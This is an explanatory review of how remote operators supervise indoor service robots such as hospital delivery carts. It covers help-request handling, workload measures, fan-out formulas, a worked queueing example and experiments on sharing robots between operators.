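# Remote human supervision of indoor service robots and the effects of information overload

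## What a remote operator of indoor robots does

A service robot does useful work for people outside industrial production. Inside buildings, service robots carry meals and laboratory samples, clean floors, patrol at night, check stock on shelves or talk to visitors. They drive themselves for most of the day. When a robot fails, or its software cannot find an acceptable way to continue, a remote operator looks through its cameras and helps. The operator may be in another city and look after robots in many buildings at once. The nurse who unloads the robot and the guest waiting for a meal are not operators, although an operator may well phone one of them.

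One example is the Tug, a low motorised platform that tows carts in hospitals and is made by the Pittsburgh company Aethon. *R2D2's next assignment* (Gold, 2016) reports 27 Tugs at one San Francisco hospital and more than 157,000 trips in a year. According to CIO's *At UCSF Medical Center, robot-aided healthcare is here*, the robots there open doors and call lifts by themselves and need a person only when they get stuck. Aethon's *It's more than a delivery robot* advertises a command centre that monitors the robots around the clock and intervenes when necessary. Even infrequent problems can create regular work for operators. The San Francisco hospital's total averages about 430 trips a day, so if one in fifty went wrong (an invented rate), operators would have eight or nine problems a day from that building alone.

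Engineers call this division of labour supervisory control. A person sets goals, monitors and intervenes, while the robot handles moment-to-moment control. This suits remote work because the robot makes fast corrections on board, so a second of network delay holds up the operator's instruction but does not make the robot swerve. An intervention is any action by the operator that changes what a robot is doing, from approving a plan with one click to driving the robot for ten minutes.

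### One help request from start to finish

Suppose that a robot leaves an intensive care unit with blood samples for the laboratory. Valner, Masnavi and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments*, automated such a route at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia, with two doors and a narrow, busy hallway on the way. Halfway along the hallway somebody has parked a bed. (The bed is made up; the steps that follow are ones that companies and researchers describe.)

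The robot's sensors pick up the bed and the robot stops. This is not yet a problem, because many obstacles in a hallway are people who will walk on. The software needs a rule for when a stop becomes a problem, such as when the robot has made no progress towards its goal for a set period. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes one such rule for a corridor with room for only the robot or a person. If the robot is within 2.5 metres of a person and makes no progress, it should switch to a recovery mode, back out and wait at the side. This did not always work. When the person kept walking, as somebody staring at a phone might, the robot got stuck in the corridor. Its developers accepted this for the time being because the alternative was a collision. Crowds are harder still, and Valner and colleagues had no way to detect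 a congested hallway and report it to their fleet software.

The first delay is the time the robot waits before calling an operator, and the right length isn't obvious. A long wait holds up the samples, but a short one fills the operator's screen with stops that would have cleared by themselves. People watching robots also have to decide how long to wait before acting. One participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) gave a robot stuck against a wall 10 to 20 seconds before stepping in, because it sometimes freed itself in that time.

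When the limit passes, the robot sends a help request, which is an alert that requires a decision or an action from the operator. An alert is any message that draws attention to a robot, and some, such as a notice that the battery is at 30 per cent, may require no response. Michael Bearman of Vecna, which makes warehouse robots, told Achelpohl in *Say goodbye to 'robot wranglers'* that the alert enters a queue, a remote agent claims it, and one button opens that robot's view with its camera and sensor data. The robot stands still until somebody claims the request, and the length of the wait depends largely on how many other robots are waiting for help. A weak signal can also delay the request before it reaches the queue. At Tartu, a 4G connection worked better than the hospital's public Wi-Fi, but the team still had to check the building for dead zones.

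The operator now has to work out what the picture shows. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The operator has to build it almost from nothing because they were busy with a different robot a moment ago. The map shows the robot's estimated position, and the camera shows the side of a mattress. The operator still needs to know whether someone is about to push the bed away, whether there is another corridor and how urgent the samples are. A forward-facing camera may not answer any of these questions, and looking for the answers takes time.

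The operator then tells the robot to wait another minute, back out, or take a detour. Some faults need a repair first. Michael Sayre, who runs Cognicept, a Singapore company that sells remote help for robots, described the two most common ones in an interview with The Robot Report. In a localisation failure, the robot's software has lost track of the robot's position, and the operator matches the sensor readings to the map by hand. In a lockout, the motors have shut down after a bump or an unexpected movement and stay off until the operator releases them. Junior staff at Cognicept handle most calls. They pass the more technical ones to a line manager in charge of five operators, which also takes time.

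A remote operator cannot move some obstacles, such as a bed, by instructing the robot. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) gives the example of a cable on the floor, which the operator can see but cannot pick up. The operator has to call the ward and wait for someone to walk over. Aethon's marketing head, quoted in Yardi's *Medical Robots*, gave the company's own figure for such cases as about three per cent of alerts.

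Finally, the robot plans its path and drives off. A careful operator watches it for the first few metres, because a failed instruction leads to a second request. The operator then has to resume whatever work the first request interrupted.

Genua and colleagues drew on an earlier user study with a nursing robot to set the time to resolve a problem at 40 to 90 seconds for a remote helper and 10 to 50 seconds for one in the room. Their robot was fetching medicines from shelves and had trouble with hidden or oversized objects, so these times give only an order of magnitude for a blocked corridor.

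### How much the person decides

Operators can be involved to very different degrees, and the degrees differ most in what happens when the operator does nothing.

| Degree of involvement | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Controls the robot's movements directly | The robot should stop |
| Approval of single actions | Confirms each proposed action before the robot carries it out | The robot waits |
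| Supervisory control | Sets goals, monitors and steps in | The robot carries on |
| Help on request | Attends to a robot only after it sends a help request | The robot carries on until it needs help, then waits |

*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes several clear cases from road vehicles. A self-driving shuttle in Bryan, Texas, needs a remote operator's authorisation to restart after it has stopped for a pedestrian or an object. Nissan's operators draw a path around an obstacle on a screen, and the vehicle drives it. Connection quality matters most in full remote driving. To make its test arena realistic, *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) delayed every command by one second and cut the video to 2.5 images per second, difficulties it describes as common in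 remote operation. Under those conditions, telling a robot to take another corridor would be quicker and less risky than steering it past a bed and two nurses.

An operator can move through several of these degrees while handling a single request, for example by approving a detour and then steering the robot if the detour fails.

Approval and monitoring are easy to confuse because both involve a person at a screen who can overrule the robot, and a company can describe either as human oversight. However, they put quite different loads on the operator. If the operator is busy or absent, a robot that needs approval waits, which delays the task, while a robot that is only monitored carries on with its mistake, which reduces safety or quality. Monitoring therefore depends on the operator noticing problems without a prompt.

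Many systems include decision support, which is software that ranks, explains or recommends actions and leaves the choice to the operator. After two hundred correct detour recommendations, an operator may approve the next one without looking at the map. The log still records an approval, but that approval no longer protects anyone from a bad recommendation. Over-reliance means accepting an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, without adequate checking.

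### What is different indoors

Much of the research on remote supervision comes from drones, rescue robots and road vehicles. The most useful difference indoors is that a robot can nearly always stop. A fixed-wing drone cannot, and Mutzenich and colleagues note that even a driverless car that has stopped safely may be in a line of traffic, where it endangers other people. Delivery robots move at walking pace or below. In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated hospital transport and assumed speeds of 54 metres a minute for robots and 72 for human porters. Gold describes a Tug that halted about two feet from a visitor who had deliberately stepped in front of it. When no operator answers, the usual fallback is for the robot to stop by itself in a safe place, which indoors usually causes little disruption. Stopping in front of a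 lift causes more. Valner and colleagues advise keeping robots away from lifts as far as possible because hospital traffic is so time-critical. They also want medical staff to be able to halt a robot and get it out of the way, which is hard with a heavy one.

A remote operator has to work out whether a stopped robot is broken or just held up by a closed door or a full lift before helping it, because these look the same on a map. Doors can also fail to open. At Tartu, the researchers opened one door with a small motor that swiped a key card, and the door devices ran out of power. People are near the robots all day and can interfere with them too. Children at the San Francisco hospital enjoyed chasing the Tugs down the hall. Robots can also block each other, and nurses there described two Tugs stuck near their station, each waiting for the other to pass.

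Operators of rescue robots also help direct the search. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 search missions in which operators intervened to get robots over difficult terrain and out of dead ends, but also to send them to priority areas or help them find more objects. A hospital delivery has a known map and a fixed destination, so its operator mostly deals with interruptions. Findings from rescue robots about interpreting a scene through a poor camera probably apply to delivery robots too, but those about search strategy probably do not.

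Remote operators of indoor robots can also call someone on site. Sayre recalled a wedding at which a drunk man dragged a robot down the hallway. The remote staff could see the picture swinging and had to phone the hotel. But helping robots takes up the time of staff on site. In one of Siwek and Świetlicka's experiments, two robots took up 56.4 minutes of porters' time per 100 beds per day for support work such as loading, cleaning and recovery, while the porters' idle stretches of ten minutes or more shrank by 11.5 minutes. Urgent deliveries that were late or incomplete rose by 0.82 percentage points. The failure rates and staffing were assumptions, so the results illustrate the risk of hidden work but are not estimates for any real hospital. They do show why a stopped robot can be urgent even when it has stopped safely and nobody is in danger, because a ward is still waiting for what is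 in the cart.

### Overload, workload and time pressure

Three terms describe different things that can go wrong for the operator. Information overload means that more information arrives than the operator can process in the time available. Workload is the mental demand the task places on the operator. Time pressure means that the operator has less time than they would choose to take. The three often occur together, for example at lunchtime, when five meal robots call the operator within a minute.

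Information overload, high workload and time pressure can each occur without the others during one operator's night shift. At two o'clock, forty robots are sending routine status messages faster than anyone could read them. No robot is asking for help and nothing is due, so the operator lets the messages scroll past and misses the one that mattered. This is information overload with low workload and no deadline. At three o'clock, an empty robot parks in a bay with a contradictory map. All the facts fit on one screen and the robot can stay there until morning, but finding the contradiction takes hard thought, so only the workload is high. At four o'clock, a robot requests permission to enter an open lift. The operator can see at a glance that the lift is empty, but the door closes in five seconds. This is time pressure with hardly any information or effort.

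The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a filter for status messages would have helped at two o'clock but not at three or four. The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments. Adding robots to the screen usually raises all three at once, so a drop in performance has several possible causes.

### How researchers measure the operator's work

The time measures are easiest to see on a clock. Take the parked bed again, with invented times:

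- 10:00:00, the robot stops.
- 10:00:20, it sends the help request.
- 10:01:05, the operator opens the request.
- 10:02:05, the operator has sent a detour and turns to something else.
- 10:02:15, the robot moves.

Response time is the time from the request until the operator takes it up, in this case 45 seconds. Handling time, which early papers call interaction time, is the time the operator needs to understand and resolve the problem, here 60 seconds. Robot idle time is the whole time the robot stands still, 135 seconds. An interface that halved handling time would cut idle time by 30 seconds, or 22 per cent, and an operator who was free to answer immediately would cut it by 45 seconds.

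Definitions vary significantly between papers. Genua and colleagues define robot idle time as the period in which the robot remains in a fault state awaiting resolution, but they measure it from when the failure reaches an operator. By their measure, the idle time in the example is 115 seconds, and it would be the same if the robot had taken longer to recognise the fault.

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without the operator's attention. Estimates of fan-out, the number of robots one operator can serve at once, start from neglect time and handling time. Utilisation is the share of working time the operator spends busy with robots. An operator who handles 24 requests an hour at 60 seconds each has a utilisation of 40 per cent.

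An operator's speed is a poor measure of performance unless accuracy is measured too. To measure accuracy, researchers count missed events, such as a robot that drifts off its route while the operator is looking elsewhere, and errors, such as instructing the wrong robot or approving a bad plan. An unnecessary rescue is also an error, though not everyone counts it. Missed events are much easier to count in a laboratory, where the experimenter planted them and knows the total. In a working fleet, an event that nobody noticed may leave no record.

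The standard instrument for measuring workload is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time demand, performance, effort and frustration. Participants fill it in after a task, and researchers either average the scales or weight them by how important each participant considers them. Because it measures how hard the work felt, two operators with the same utilisation can give quite different scores, and an operator who has given up on half the messages may report a comfortable shift.

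Tests of situation awareness try to measure what operators know about the situation. In the best-known method, the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and asks questions such as which robot is blocked, why, and which one will need help next. The method's great advantage over asking people how aware they felt is that the answers can be scored as right or wrong. Its drawback is that it can't be used in a real setting such as a hospital corridor, where the experimenter can't pause events. Field studies therefore have to rely on self-ratings or on questions asked during the work, though those questions add another interruption.

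## Mathematical models of how many robots one person can serve

The simplest model of an operator's capacity uses only neglect time, which is how long a robot runs before it needs help, and handling time, which is how long the operator takes to help it. Suppose a delivery robot has an average neglect time of 60 minutes and a handling time of 2 minutes. (Both numbers are invented, and later examples reuse them.) While that robot runs, the operator can help 30 others, so one operator can serve 31 robots in total.

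$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{handling time}} + 1$$

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) derives the formula from neglect time and interaction time (handling time). It defines neglect time as ending when the robot's performance drops below a threshold, and interaction time as ending when the robot is back at peak performance. The robots must be identical and independent of each other.

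For mixed fleets, they test whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to help every other robot in the meantime, instead of calculating a maximum number of robots. A fleet of 19 of the delivery robots and a floor scrubber that snags on something every 10 minutes fails this test, because one round of the delivery robots takes 38 minutes. The test is strict, since this fleet would keep the operator busy for only about 78 per cent of the time, and an operator who interrupted the round to free the scrubber could probably cope.

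A year earlier, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, had proposed a slightly different version:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{activity time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

Activity time is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command. It differs from neglect time because a robot can work while the operator is still watching it. A car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering, so activity time and interaction time are nearly equal and one person can drive only one car. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup, then runs for months.

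Olsen and Wood write activity time as neglect time plus the part of the interaction during which the robot is also working. If the robot works throughout the interaction, their formula is the same as Crandall and colleagues'. If it stands still, as a delivery robot behind a parked bed does, the result is one lower. In the example, Olsen and Wood's formula gives 30, the number of robots running, while Crandall and colleagues' gives 31, which includes the one the operator is helping. The difference is negligible at 30 but matters for a robot that needs attention half the time.

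### Measuring neglect time and fan-out

Interaction time is hard to measure because operators spend most of it thinking. Olsen and Wood therefore measured the other quantities, using simulated robots that searched mazes for targets.

The researchers first measured neglect time by putting a robot at a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The resulting times were much too long. Videotapes showed that people steered robots away from dead ends before the robots reached them, and set nearby goals because they didn't trust the robots with distant ones. Estimates based on an indoor fleet's logs could have the same error. A robot may run for an hour between failures, but if the operator checks on it every ten minutes, its neglect time in practice is closer to ten minutes.

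Olsen and Wood got better results with activity time, which runs from when a robot receives a command until it stops or receives another. To measure fan-out, they gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving on average.

Olsen and Wood tested the formula with three kinds of robot that had the same controls. The "simple" robot stopped at the first obstacle, the "bounce" robot deflected off obstacles, and the "plan" robot found its own way round obstacles within sensor range. They define interaction effort as activity time divided by fan-out. If the formula holds, interaction effort should depend on the controls and be the same for all three robots. Eight people at a time raced for prize money, because some paid volunteers in earlier sessions had not really tried.

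| Robot | Fan-out, many obstacles | Effort, many obstacles | Fan-out, fewer obstacles | Effort, fewer obstacles | Effort, many obstacles, small display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 | 4.48 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 | 3.63 |

With many obstacles, fan-out more than tripled from the simple robot to the planning one, while the differences in effort were not statistically significant. The same held with fewer obstacles. These results give the formula only limited support. Olsen and Wood calculated effort from the formula they were testing and had no independent timing to compare it with, and a non-significant difference between small groups is weak evidence that effort was equal.

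The small display, which forced people to scroll, raised effort by 25 to 46 per cent, as a measure of interface quality ought to show. But the simple robot now differed from the other two, which the formula does not predict. Its fan-out had dropped to 1.12, and people were spending nearly all their time entering commands and hardly any planning. In a further test, the bounce robot ran at five speeds. Fan-out fell from 4.44 at the slowest speed to 1.62 at the fastest, as expected, but effort also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53, although the controls were unchanged. Olsen and Wood concluded that each robot takes more effort to control when the operator has more robots to keep track of, and this is the most important weakness of the formula.

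Crandall and colleagues measured neglect tolerance, their term for neglect time and interaction time as a pair, by having forty students guide a simulated robot through mazes. When the students finished with the robot, the software locked them out for a set time of between 5 and 60 seconds and gave them arithmetic or a second robot instead. Repeating this with many lengths of neglect produced one curve for how performance declines during neglect and another for how it recovers when the operator returns. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a series of waypoints still performed at about 40 per cent of its capacity. Robots steered by joystick or given one instruction per junction were at or near zero.

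The researchers repeated the comparison with a real robot in a condemned building, with eight students taking part and Tetris as the distraction. The waypoint robot again tolerated neglect better, but its peak performance was lower than that of the robot that took one instruction per junction. They attributed the change largely to localisation, since a waypoint on the map did not always match the right place on the floor. Indoor robots still have this problem, so neglect times from simulation are likely to be too long.

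Neglect time also depends on the chosen performance threshold. For the same delivery robot in the same corridor, a hospital that only checks whether the robot is moving will get a longer neglect time than one that checks whether the samples will arrive on time.

### Why fan-out is a ceiling

With 31 robots, the operator in the example is busy every minute of the shift, because one full cycle for a robot lasts 62 minutes and serving 31 robots for 2 minutes each also takes 62 minutes. This works only if the requests arrive at perfectly even intervals. In a building they arrive at random, so three robots may call within a minute and then none for a quarter of an hour. The operator cannot use that idle time to serve later requests, and robots that call close together have to wait their turn.

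Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula. They distinguish the time a robot waits while the operator is thinking about its problem, the time it waits in a queue behind others, and the time it waits because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. They count the thinking as part of interaction time and add the rest separately:

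$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1$$

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, one person supervised four military drones. Accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent. The largest cause was the operator not noticing that a drone needed attention. Even with highly automated drones, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the reduction was 36 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell still regard the corrected figure as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

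Those percentages come from drones attacking targets under time pressure. Help requests from an indoor robot remove much of the problem of noticing when it needs attention, but only for failures the robot can detect. A robot that is cleaning the wrong room sends no request, so a person has to notice the mistake. According to *Attune* (2026), operators in mature deployments watch camera feeds for long periods, either continuously or with alerts that direct them to exceptions. The simple formula leaves out time spent watching unless the researcher has counted it as interaction.

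Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse above 70 per cent utilisation. That figure is a rule of thumb from other kinds of supervision, but a maximum number of robots calculated at 100 per cent utilisation is clearly not a sound basis for a staffing plan.

### A worked queue for twenty robots

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, handles random arrivals directly. The operator is the server and the robots are the customers. Unlike most customers, a robot that is already waiting sends no new request, so the longer the queue, the fewer robots are left to join it. *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, by Gao, Cummings and Solovey, includes this difference in its model.

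In an example with invented numbers, one operator looks after 20 robots. Each robot runs for an average of 60 minutes before it needs help, and the operator takes an average of 2 minutes to help it. Both times follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are long. The operator handles requests in the order they arrive, although a real control room might put urgent deliveries first.

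1. Suppose that *n* robots are stopped, either waiting or getting help. The other 20 − *n* are running, so new requests arrive at a rate of (20 − *n*)/60 a minute. The operator finishes requests at a rate of 1/2 a minute.
2. Over a long period, the number of stopped robots must go up from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it comes back down. The share of time with *n* + 1 stopped is therefore the share with *n* stopped multiplied by (20 − *n*)/30.
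3. Give the state with no robots stopped a weight of 1. The next weights are 20/30 = 0.667, then 0.667 × 19/30 = 0.422, then 0.253, and so on. All 21 weights add up to 2.631. The operator is free for 1/2.631 of the time, or 38 per cent, and busy for 62 per cent.
4. An operator who is busy 62 per cent of the time, at 2 minutes a request, completes 0.31 requests a minute.
5. Shared among 20 robots, this means that each robot gets help once every 20/0.31 = 64.5 minutes. It spends 60 of those minutes running and 2 getting help. The remaining 2.5 minutes are the mean wait.

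Suppose a cluttered screen raises handling time to 2.5 minutes because the operator has to search through irrelevant messages for the right map. The 30 in the second step becomes 24, the weights add up to 3.890, and the remaining steps work the same way.

| Twenty robots, one operator | 2 minutes' handling | 2.5 minutes' handling |
|---|---|---|
| Robots allowed by the simple formula | 31 | 25 |
| Operator's utilisation | 62% | 74% |
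| Requests completed per hour | 18.6 | 17.8 |
| Time from one rescue of a robot to its next | 64.5 minutes | 67.3 minutes |
| Mean wait before help begins | 2.5 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Robots stopped at a typical moment | 1.4 | 2.2 |

With 20 robots, increasing the handling time from 2 to 2.5 minutes per request nearly doubles the wait. The simple formula does not predict this, since 20 robots is still well below its revised limit of 25. The number of completed requests barely falls, so a manager who counts them would see little change. Utilisation, however, rises above 70 per cent. To stay below that level, the operator could supervise up to 22 robots at 2 minutes per request, but only 18 at 2.5 minutes.

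Waits also vary widely around the mean. With a handling time of 2 minutes, about 41 per cent of requests arrive when the operator is free and do not wait. The others wait 4.3 minutes on average. Assigning all 31 robots to the operator would raise the mean wait across all requests to about 8 minutes.

Robots waiting for help make no new requests, so requests arrive more slowly as the queue grows. A textbook queue with an endless supply of customers, who arrive regardless of how many are waiting, would give mean waits of 4 and 12.5 minutes for the two cases instead of 2.5 and 4.8. Formulas designed for call centres therefore overstate the waits in a small fleet. However, requests slow down only because robots are stopped in corridors, where they aren't delivering anything.

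Cummings and Mitchell's formula takes some care to apply because the waiting time in the queue depends on the number of robots, which the formula is supposed to find. In the illustration, with 2 minutes' handling, the two sides of the formula are equal at about 17 robots, a little over half of the original 31. This calculation still excludes the time that failures go unnoticed.

Fan-out is also limited because it depends only on the ratio of running time to help time. Robots that run for 600 minutes and then need 20 minutes of help have the same fan-out, 31, as robots that run for 60 minutes and need 2, and the same number of them keeps the operator just as busy. But every time in the queue is ten times as long, so the mean wait for help in a fleet of 20 is 25 minutes instead of 2.5. A fleet with rare, difficult faults can therefore have the same fan-out and utilisation as one with frequent,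 easy faults, but make a ward wait much longer for a delivery.

### When robots fail together

Both the formula and the queue treat failures as independent, but many failures inside a building are not. Robots share lifts, doors, Wi-Fi and a map server, and a fault in any of these can stop several robots at once.

If a lift fails while eight robots are heading for it and the operator has to redirect each one separately, the last robot waits 14 minutes and the average wait is 7 minutes. If one instruction can redirect all eight, the problem takes a couple of minutes to resolve. In this case, the number of robots matters less than whether the software groups the eight requests as one fault.

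A network outage is worse. Suppose it stops all 20 robots and each needs 2 minutes of the operator's time when the connection returns. Clearing 20 requests should take 40 minutes, but robots released early start to need help again before the last ones are moving, so on average about an hour passes before the operator is next free. Requests during that hour wait about 17 minutes on average. Over an eight-hour shift with one such outage, the mean wait doubles to about 5 minutes, while utilisation rises only from 62 to about 67 per cent. The 5-minute mean doesn't describe any part of the shift well, because robots wait about half as long for most of the day and more than three times as long after the outage.

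A recent estimate of operator load comes with a warning on exactly this point. In July 2026, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, described a robot arm that practised tasks such as placing a disk on a rod, and reset the scene by itself for the next attempt. When a reset failed, a person restored the scene. They timed one arm on each of four tasks and asked how busy one operator would be with ten arms:

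$$\text{utilisation} = \text{number of robots} \times \frac{\text{total intervention time}}{\text{total time running by itself}}$$

The disk task needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds of running, so ten arms would take up an average of 8.5 per cent of one person's time. The test-tube task needed 42 seconds in 1,365, which would take up 30.8 per cent. The other two tasks would take up 22.3 and 23.6 per cent. Qiao and colleagues point out that they ran no experiment with several robots, and that these averages set no upper limit on how many alerts could arrive at once or how long an arm might wait for help. They suggest staggering the arms' schedules and queueing the alerts that still coincide, but have not measured whether this helps.

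The warning deserves more weight than the percentages. The queue depends on whether the total of 42 seconds is one long repair or several short ones. The estimate is also based on less than 42 minutes of running time per task and leaves no time for noticing an alert or switching between arms. An arm at a bench also doesn't encounter the lunchtime crowds that an indoor service robot might. The method is still useful as a first check, because if the same calculation gave 90 per cent for an indoor fleet, the problem would be clear without a queueing model.

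Siwek and Świetlicka note that utilisation does not show whether a worker is available where a robot needs one. This is a further limitation when help has to come in person.

### Adding more operators

Two operators with 20 robots each could keep their fleets separate or share one queue of 40. With the 2-minute handling time from the illustration, sharing cuts the mean wait from 2.5 minutes to 1.1, although each operator is about as busy as before. The wait falls because one operator no longer sits idle while requests queue for the other. The calculation excludes time spent agreeing on who takes which robot. It also requires each operator to be able to help any of the 40 robots equally fast, which is doubtful if the robots are in two unfamiliar hospitals.

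Gao and colleagues tested whether two people supervising robots together should divide them or share them. In their experiment, 24 pairs of people looked for victims through the cameras of 24 simulated rescue robots. In half of the pairs, each person took 12 robots, and in the other half, both people shared all 24. The two groups performed about equally well, but the pairs who shared reported lower workload and talked more, for an average of 178 seconds compared with 53. Among the pairs who shared, those who talked more made fewer errors.

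The researchers then used the timings from these sessions to build a simulation of backup, in which one team member helps another who has fallen behind. The simulation reproduced the numbers of victims found and missed, though this is a fairly weak test because the timings came from the same people. They then made one simulated operator two to six times slower than the other. The slow operator was busy for about three times as long as the other when they had separate robots, and about one and a half times as long when they shared them. The number of missed victims also grew more slowly with shared robots.

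Sharing worked less well when one operator made less effort. Gao and colleagues had one simulated operator repeatedly ignore the queue for five seconds at a time, and the other operator picked up the extra work. If the work was evenly spread to begin with, giving each operator separate robots then balanced it better than sharing. They conclude that backup is worth having only when the load is uneven. This is consistent with the halved wait in the calculation above, because they measured how the work divides over a whole session. A load that is even over a session can still be very uneven for five minutes, during which a robot waits.

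Adding operators does not always get more work done. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010), Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 16 people work alone and 16 pairs work together in a simulated search for explosives. When the task was to find bombs in five buildings with six robots, people working alone kept 3.47 robots in use on average, while people in pairs kept 2.19 each. Pairs found somewhat fewer bombs per person, though the difference was not significant. Whetten and colleagues attribute this to task saturation, meaning that there was not enough work for the extra robots. Olsen and Wood had also observed this effect. The same happens with delivery robots when they outnumber the orders or are all queueing for one lift.

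A harder version added eight robots that swept the ground for mines. People working alone found 28 mines on average, while people in pairs found 15.25 each. The mines near the doors were easy to find and had to be cleared before the other robots could enter, while the remaining mines were scattered and mattered less. Whetten and colleagues call this pattern, in which the remaining work becomes harder and less relevant as the job goes on, task diffusion. The second operator is therefore not to blame for the lower count per person. A stock-checking fleet might show the same pattern, with most shelves scanned quickly and the last few behind pallets.

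People in pairs were under less strain in the harder version. They answered 42 per cent more of the questions from a simulated commander and reported 27 per cent less time pressure. Whetten and colleagues simulated how this spare capacity might affect performance. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one with ten, even after a 20 per cent deduction for communication. Performance with a single operator was best at half the maximum load.

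That result depends on the simulation's assumption that a robot's performance declines steadily from the moment the operator turns away, so an early visit always helps. This may be reasonable for a robot that gradually loses its position on the map, but a delivery robot driving down a clear corridor gains nothing from an extra visit. For such robots, spare capacity is valuable mainly because somebody is free when the next one stops.

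### Whether handling time stays constant

All the calculations so far use a fixed average for handling time, which is the assumption most likely to fail in a busy control room. Olsen and Wood break interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. Choosing takes longer with more robots on the screen, and recalling takes longer when the robots are in more varied situations. Their experiment with different speeds fits this, as effort per robot was 39 per cent higher at a fan-out of 4.44 than at 1.62. The experiment used one type of simulated robot in a maze, and speed changed along with fan-out, so the size of the effect would not carry over to a hospital, though the direction probably would.

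A small change to the worked example shows how much this matters. Let handling take 2 minutes when only one robot has stopped, and let every further robot in the queue add a tenth of that, or 12 seconds. Mean handling time over the shift rises to just 2.4 minutes. The mean wait rises from 2.5 minutes to 6.0. If handling took a steady 2.4 minutes regardless of the queue, the wait would be 4.3. The slowdown does more damage than its average suggests because it comes precisely when the most robots are waiting, and each delay then lengthens the queue that caused it. (The 12 seconds are a guess, and no study cited here has measured them for indoor robots.)

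Operators might also speed up when a queue builds. This would shorten the wait in the model, but the model does not include mistakes. Gao and colleagues note that limiting the time spent on each robot may increase both the number of tasks completed and the error rate. If a hurried operator sends a robot back into the same blocked corridor, the handling time is short, but the robot needs help again a minute later, so neglect time falls too.

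People also change how they work when they cannot keep up. Crandall and colleagues used their measurements from single robots to predict how fast 24 other people would complete a search with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with robots that needed frequent instructions, people finished sooner than predicted. They had spread the robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one, and ignored robots with nothing nearby. The predictions still ranked the teams in nearly the right order. An operator of delivery robots has less freedom to work this way, because a robot carrying blood samples to the laboratory cannot be swapped for a closer one.

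The models are therefore more reliable for comparing two designs than for setting the number of robots per person. To set that number, a company would need handling times from its own operators at several levels of load, including the busiest half-hours. Most published values come from students guiding simulated robots for less than two hours.

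## Laboratory experiments on workload, interruptions and time pressure

Laboratory experiments show how people differ from the steady, attentive operator assumed in the queueing models when several robots need attention. Hardly any of these experiments used service robots. In the one closest to indoor service work, people watched videos from robots driving through a building. Most of the others used simulated rescue robots, military vehicles, self-driving shuttles or robot arms.

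### What happens as robots are added

In *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024) reviewed experiments in which one person handled several highly automated mobile robots through a screen. They kept 35 of 658 records, excluding military work, swarms with a common goal and studies with only one or two participants. Search and rescue was the most common setting, and one study used social robots in a shopping mall.

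About half of the 35 studies varied the number of robots per operator. In some, adding robots led to more damaged robots or poorer task performance, because the operator's workload rose or the operator could no longer give every robot enough attention. Few studies looked for the number of robots beyond which adding another stops improving the result. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski cite one study in which performance seemed to level off at six robots, and two that proposed a fan-out of nine.

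The difference between limits of six and nine robots means little. The study that found a limit of six tested teams of two, four, six and eight robots, and the studies that proposed nine tested teams of four, eight and twelve, so none of them could locate the limit precisely. The limit also depends on neglect time, which is likely to be much shorter for search robots than for delivery robots.

Studies disagree more seriously about automation. Some researchers argue that it reduces workload and improves performance, because the robots need less input and the software directs the operator's attention. Others found that more automation does not necessarily improve performance. The studies may disagree partly because they compare different outcomes. For example, an operator of highly automated robots can have a lower workload but take longer to work out what is wrong when a robot fails.

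Of the 22 studies that measured workload, 18 used the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski warn that scores on such questionnaires seem to change little when the task changes.

### Attention to one robot at a time

An operator who is studying one robot's camera view can at most glance at the rest of the fleet. How much this matters depends on what the other robots can do in the meantime.

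*HORUS* (2025) compares a mixed-reality interface for managing teams of mobile robots with plain teleoperation. People who had only teleoperation often handled one robot at a time, which made exploration less efficient. People with the new interface tended to send robots to different areas. Average workload was almost the same in both groups (2.43 and 2.48 on a five-point scale), so overload probably doesn't explain why people handled robots one at a time. A simpler explanation is that a teleoperated robot moves only while somebody drives it. The researchers observed these strategies but did not count how often people used them.

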